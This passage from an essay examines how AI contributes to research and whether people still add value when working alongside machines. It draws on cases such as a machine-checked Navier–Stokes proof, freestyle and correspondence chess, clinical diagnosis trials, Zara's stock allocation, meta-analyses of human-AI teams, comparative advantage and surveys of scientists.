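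Taken literally, the 2014 claim was already false. But Graffiti's questions all had the same form, which Fajtlowicz had chosen, and mathematicians picked out the ones worth their time. More recent cases also depended on people's choices. ChatGPT suggested the idea for one of the top papers at the 2025 conference for AI agents after an engineer asked it for topics. Hassabis describes a Google system that arrived at a hypothesis about antibiotic resistance, but researchers at Imperial College London had already spent years developing and testing the same one.

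The documented cases show that AI can pose questions that experts find worth answering. None of those questions has been nearly as influential as Riemann's, which has shaped the work of number theorists for more than 160 years. However, judging a question's influence takes time, and general-purpose models have been capable of research for only a few years. Agents working on a long proof also pose questions of a kind when they decide which smaller results to try to prove first, though they can judge the usefulness of those questions by the final goal.

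### Ideas that are quick to check

In mathematics, an AI can produce many bad ideas with little harm. OpenAI's agents generated about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, which would take a person more than 700 years to read nonstop. Nobody had to read them all, because Lean could check the finished proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

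Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good. If a program can test an idea in a second, it can test all 10,000 in under three hours. If each test is a two-year medical trial, and hospitals can run a hundred trials at once, the same search takes 200 years. A model that succeeds in the first case might be useless in the second unless it can identify in advance the few ideas worth testing. Boden predicted this difficulty in the 1990s, when she wrote that generating ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them.

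The Navier–Stokes proof does offer some evidence of judgement. Lean can confirm each completed step, but it cannot show whether an unfinished approach will succeed. Over 88 hours, the agents and the staff who guided them had to choose which approaches to continue without the kind of score AlphaEvolve gets after every attempt. It is unclear how much of the judgement was the agents' own, because the staff redirected them.

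A quick check also leaves out much of what experts value. Lean confirms that a proof is correct, but not that anyone can learn from it. Buckmaster called the first computer-written proof of the Euler result the "most horrendous" he had ever read, and he and Alpöge spent weeks trying to understand it after Lean had verified it. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), a summary of Tao's posts, Tao warned five days before OpenAI's announcement that a company might solve the problem with enormous computing power and keep the process private. He said this would add almost nothing to mathematics.

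In fields where results can't be checked quickly, good ideas may also be scarce. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a lack of good ideas can limit a system like AlphaEvolve on broader scientific problems, and that results improved when the system read the research literature before writing any code. The agents found the enzyme system in 21 hours, but it can't be checked quickly because only laboratory experiments can show what it does.

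## Do people still add anything where the machine is stronger?

A person who is worse than a machine at a task may still improve the result by working with it. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) expected many people to stay in work this way, and based much of their argument on a form of chess in which players may use computers. Their other two examples were IBM's Watson as a doctor's partner and the shop managers of the clothing chain Zara. It is now possible to see how all three turned out.

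### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players may take advice from any person or program. The book retells Garry Kasparov's account of a 2005 online tournament, in which teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Kasparov wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer like Deep Blue, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters with better equipment. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than chess skill or computing power.

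*The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), named after the players' word for a human-engine team, reports that the winning pair ran four engines. When the engines recommended different moves, the pair had them analyse those positions more deeply.

ChessBase reported that Hydra did better in the next tournament, which a team running it won. Of the eight such tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, human-engine teams won five, the developer of the engine Rybka won two, and Hydra won one.

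The teams' advantage was smaller than Kasparov's story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the teams' moves with those of engines from the same years. The teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often they played Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their mistakes. The size of the mistakes matters more, because a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good.

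The Freestyle Battle, a chess tournament with 30 entrants, began in February 2014. After 18 of the 29 rounds, human-engine teams led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). That is an advantage of about 40 rating points, though chance alone would produce such an uneven split of wins about one time in ten. The teams also had the first move more often. With equal colours, their advantage would have been about 30 rating points.

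One game from that tournament shows how a person could still help. Erdogan Günes had to choose between exchanging queens and giving check. Several engines rated both moves as drawn. Günes trusted them and exchanged queens, which left the game level. The check would have won because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning move, and another leading engine, Houdini, still rated the move as roughly equal after 80 minutes. A player who suspected that the attack deserved a longer look could have won the game.

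By 2017 the human-engine teams had lost their lead. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* reports that an engine won that year's Ultimate Challenge, with the best team third, and concludes that engines were now clearly ahead. The scores were too close to show that. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by one of the players, Ozymandias listed two engine players with 11.5 points from 20 games and three teams with 11. A team could have closed that gap by winning one of the games it drew.

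The main task left to the human was choosing between engines that disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern's judgement that the era of human-engine teams in chess "lasted barely a decade". A reader objected that nobody should generalise to all human work from a game with fixed options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that the people who had promoted freestyle chess as a model for work had made that generalisation first. The objection is sound, since chess suits machines unusually well. But it weakens Brynjolfsson and McAfee's use of chess just as much as Gwern's.

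### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move and may use engines, so they have the best possible chance to improve on a machine's choice. Their results have become more and more even. The table gives figures for world championship finals from the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 25.9% |
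| 10th | 1978–84 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 87.5% |

The drop in the draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Without that player, 116 of 120 games were draws, or 97%. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports a rate of around 98% in many recent tournaments. Because so few games are decisive, organisers are testing a scoring system that gives one side more points for some draws.

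If 98% of games are draws, a player who wins all the rest scores only 51%, which corresponds to an advantage of about seven rating points. Any skill that people add can improve their results by no more than that.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship on a tie-break with 2 wins and 14 draws, argues that people still add something. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says he directed the long manoeuvres in his best games and used computers to check them. He thinks engines are still poor at long-term planning when the pawns are fixed. His main example, quoted in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, is a 38-move sequence that forced an opponent to advance one pawn by one square. Edwards says no computer would have found it. He then failed to find a win, so the manoeuvre did not change the result.

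The draws do not prove that people add nothing. Two perfect players would probably draw every game, so there may be little left for anyone to add, human or machine. Nearly all these games are between two people with engines, so they do not test a person with an engine against an engine alone. But someone who only copied a good engine's moves could probably draw with the world champion. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards himself warns that if correspondence players become irrelevant, other fields are unlikely to be far behind.

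### Watson and the doctors

Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted that Watson and a human doctor would be better together than either alone. Watson never became good enough to test the prediction properly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center stopped its Watson project in 2016, after spending about $62 million. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that IBM's internal documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Watson's cancer program had learned largely from a small number of invented patients instead of real records. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm.

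In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half the doctors use GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The doctors in that trial had to work out for themselves how to use the model. In a 2025 trial, Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a structured method. The clinician and a customised GPT model diagnosed each case independently, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who used their ordinary reference sources averaged 75%. Those who gave their own opinion before seeing the model's averaged 82%, and those who saw the model's first averaged 85%. The model alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who worked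 with it could have been due to chance.

So the partnership beat the doctors, as the book predicted, but there was no sign that it beat the machine.

Written cases favour the machine, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and written down what matters. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens without that help by giving 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asking them to work out what was wrong. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources. Those who used the models often left out important details when they described the problem. The study did not include doctors, but it suggests that a doctor may contribute most by getting the right facts from the patient,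 which trials with written cases do not measure.

### Zara's managers

Brynjolfsson and McAfee use Zara's shop managers as their example of people combining large-frame pattern recognition, complex communication and ideation. In their account, the managers decided what to order by walking around the shop, noticing what customers wore and talking to them. They also told headquarters which new designs would sell.

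Zara had already given part of this job to a program before the book came out. Felipe Caro, Jérémie Gallien and colleagues described it in 2010. Under the old system, shop managers requested quantities and warehouse staff adjusted them. Managers who expected a shortage had good reason to ask for more than they needed. The program combines their requests with past sales to forecast demand, then calculates which shipments should produce the most sales across all the shops. In a trial, it raised sales by 3% to 4%.

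The trial covered only how many of Zara's existing garments to send to each shop. It did not test whether a program could detect that customers were about to want something else. Zara kept using the managers' observations but took away a calculation they were badly placed to do, since each saw only one shop.

### Teams across many tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024). Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive number in the table means the human-AI team did better than the performer in the first column.

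| Team compared with | Kind of case | g |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people and AI | Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of people and AI | Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of people and AI | People better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of people and AI | AI better alone | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review is real or fake. In a creation task, they produce open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The difference between creation and decision tasks is more reliable.

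In one of the experiments, people improved on the AI's accuracy only at the task where they were better than it. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. In almost all the experiments, the human made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the machine.

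The average loss of 0.23 is probably a slight overestimate. The researchers compared each team with either the human or the machine, whichever had scored higher alone, and the higher of two scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee seem to have become more doubtful about human judgement. In *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, Collins (2018) found their story about freestyle chess too optimistic, but noted that their next book, *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, came closer to his own view.

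Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated it with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. That shortfall is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

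Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. That result is only suggestive, because the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. On creation tasks, people and generative AI performed about equally well alone. Vaccaro and colleagues do not discuss whether the earlier gain from combining the two on these tasks has lasted. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

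### Why the weaker worker may still be useful

Dividing work between people and a machine can help even when the machine is better at every part of it. Economists explain this with comparative advantage. The person or machine that gives up the least other work to do a task has a comparative advantage in it.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either 100 analyses or 10 ideas, and a person can produce either 1 analysis or 1 idea. The machine gives up 10 analyses for each idea it produces, while the person gives up only 1. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in ideas, even though the machine produces them ten times faster.

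A firm with one hour of machine time needs five ideas and wants as many analyses as possible. If the machine works alone, it spends half an hour on the ideas and does 50 analyses in the rest. If a person supplies one of the ideas, the machine needs only 24 minutes for the other four and can do 60 analyses. If the person does an analysis instead, the total is 51. An hour of the person's time therefore adds ten analyses when spent on an idea and only one when spent on analysis.

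Comparative advantage explains which task the person should do, but it does not guarantee a good wage. The machine can produce an idea in six minutes, so the firm has no reason to pay the person more for an idea than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $200 an hour, a person who produces one idea an hour can earn at most $20 an hour. If the price falls to $2, the most the person can earn is 20 cents. The comparative advantage has not changed, but nobody can live on that, and a minimum wage would make the job illegal. The person may earn even less, because someone has to explain the task and check the result. If this uses six minutes of machine time, the firm gains nothing by hiring the person.

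Whether firms keep paying people for work that machines do better depends on how scarce machine time is. In 2024 the economist Noah Smith argued that computing power will always be limited, so firms will save it for the most valuable work and pay people well to do the rest. This could happen if valuable new uses for computers appear faster than new computers. But if a firm can always buy more machine time cheaply, it has no need to ration it.

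Comparative advantage did not save working horses' jobs. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that all the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. People, unlike horses, can own machines and live on the profits, but that income does not come from a job.

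The person's best task can also change. Suppose a new machine still does 100 analyses an hour but can now produce 200 ideas. In the time each needs for one analysis, the machine could produce two ideas and the person only one. The firm should now leave ideas to the machine and have the person do analyses, although the person is as good at ideas as before.

### Are ideas still the scarce part of research?

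A similar change may be happening in science. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that AI saved respondents nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

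These are scientists' impressions, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that frequent users of AI may have been more likely to take part. Google, which sells AI, also carried out much of the study. But the result fits how long the stages of research take. blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project. If AI makes that part 100 times faster, the new length of the project is

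0.95 + 0.05 / 100 = 0.9505

of the old one. A five-year project would finish about three months early.

Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In biology and chemistry, checking often means doing an experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. In such fields, people may be needed more to carry out experiments than to come up with ideas.

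When testing is slow, good judgement about which ideas to test becomes more valuable, because an extra idea of average quality adds almost nothing. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in twenty is true. It will confirm one every two years on average, however many more of the same quality join the queue. If someone could pick out hypotheses of which one in five is true, the laboratory would confirm two a year. A growing backlog does not show that such good ideas have become plentiful. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

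Scientists still make most of the final choices about what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring a subject, they often asked the model to suggest what to investigate. When working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

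The model's influence on those choices may not always be good. Most of the scientists in the Google survey said AI was making their field's research broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Codreanu expects AI to help laboratories choose between hypotheses by scoring them for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh a likely but minor result against an unlikely but important one.
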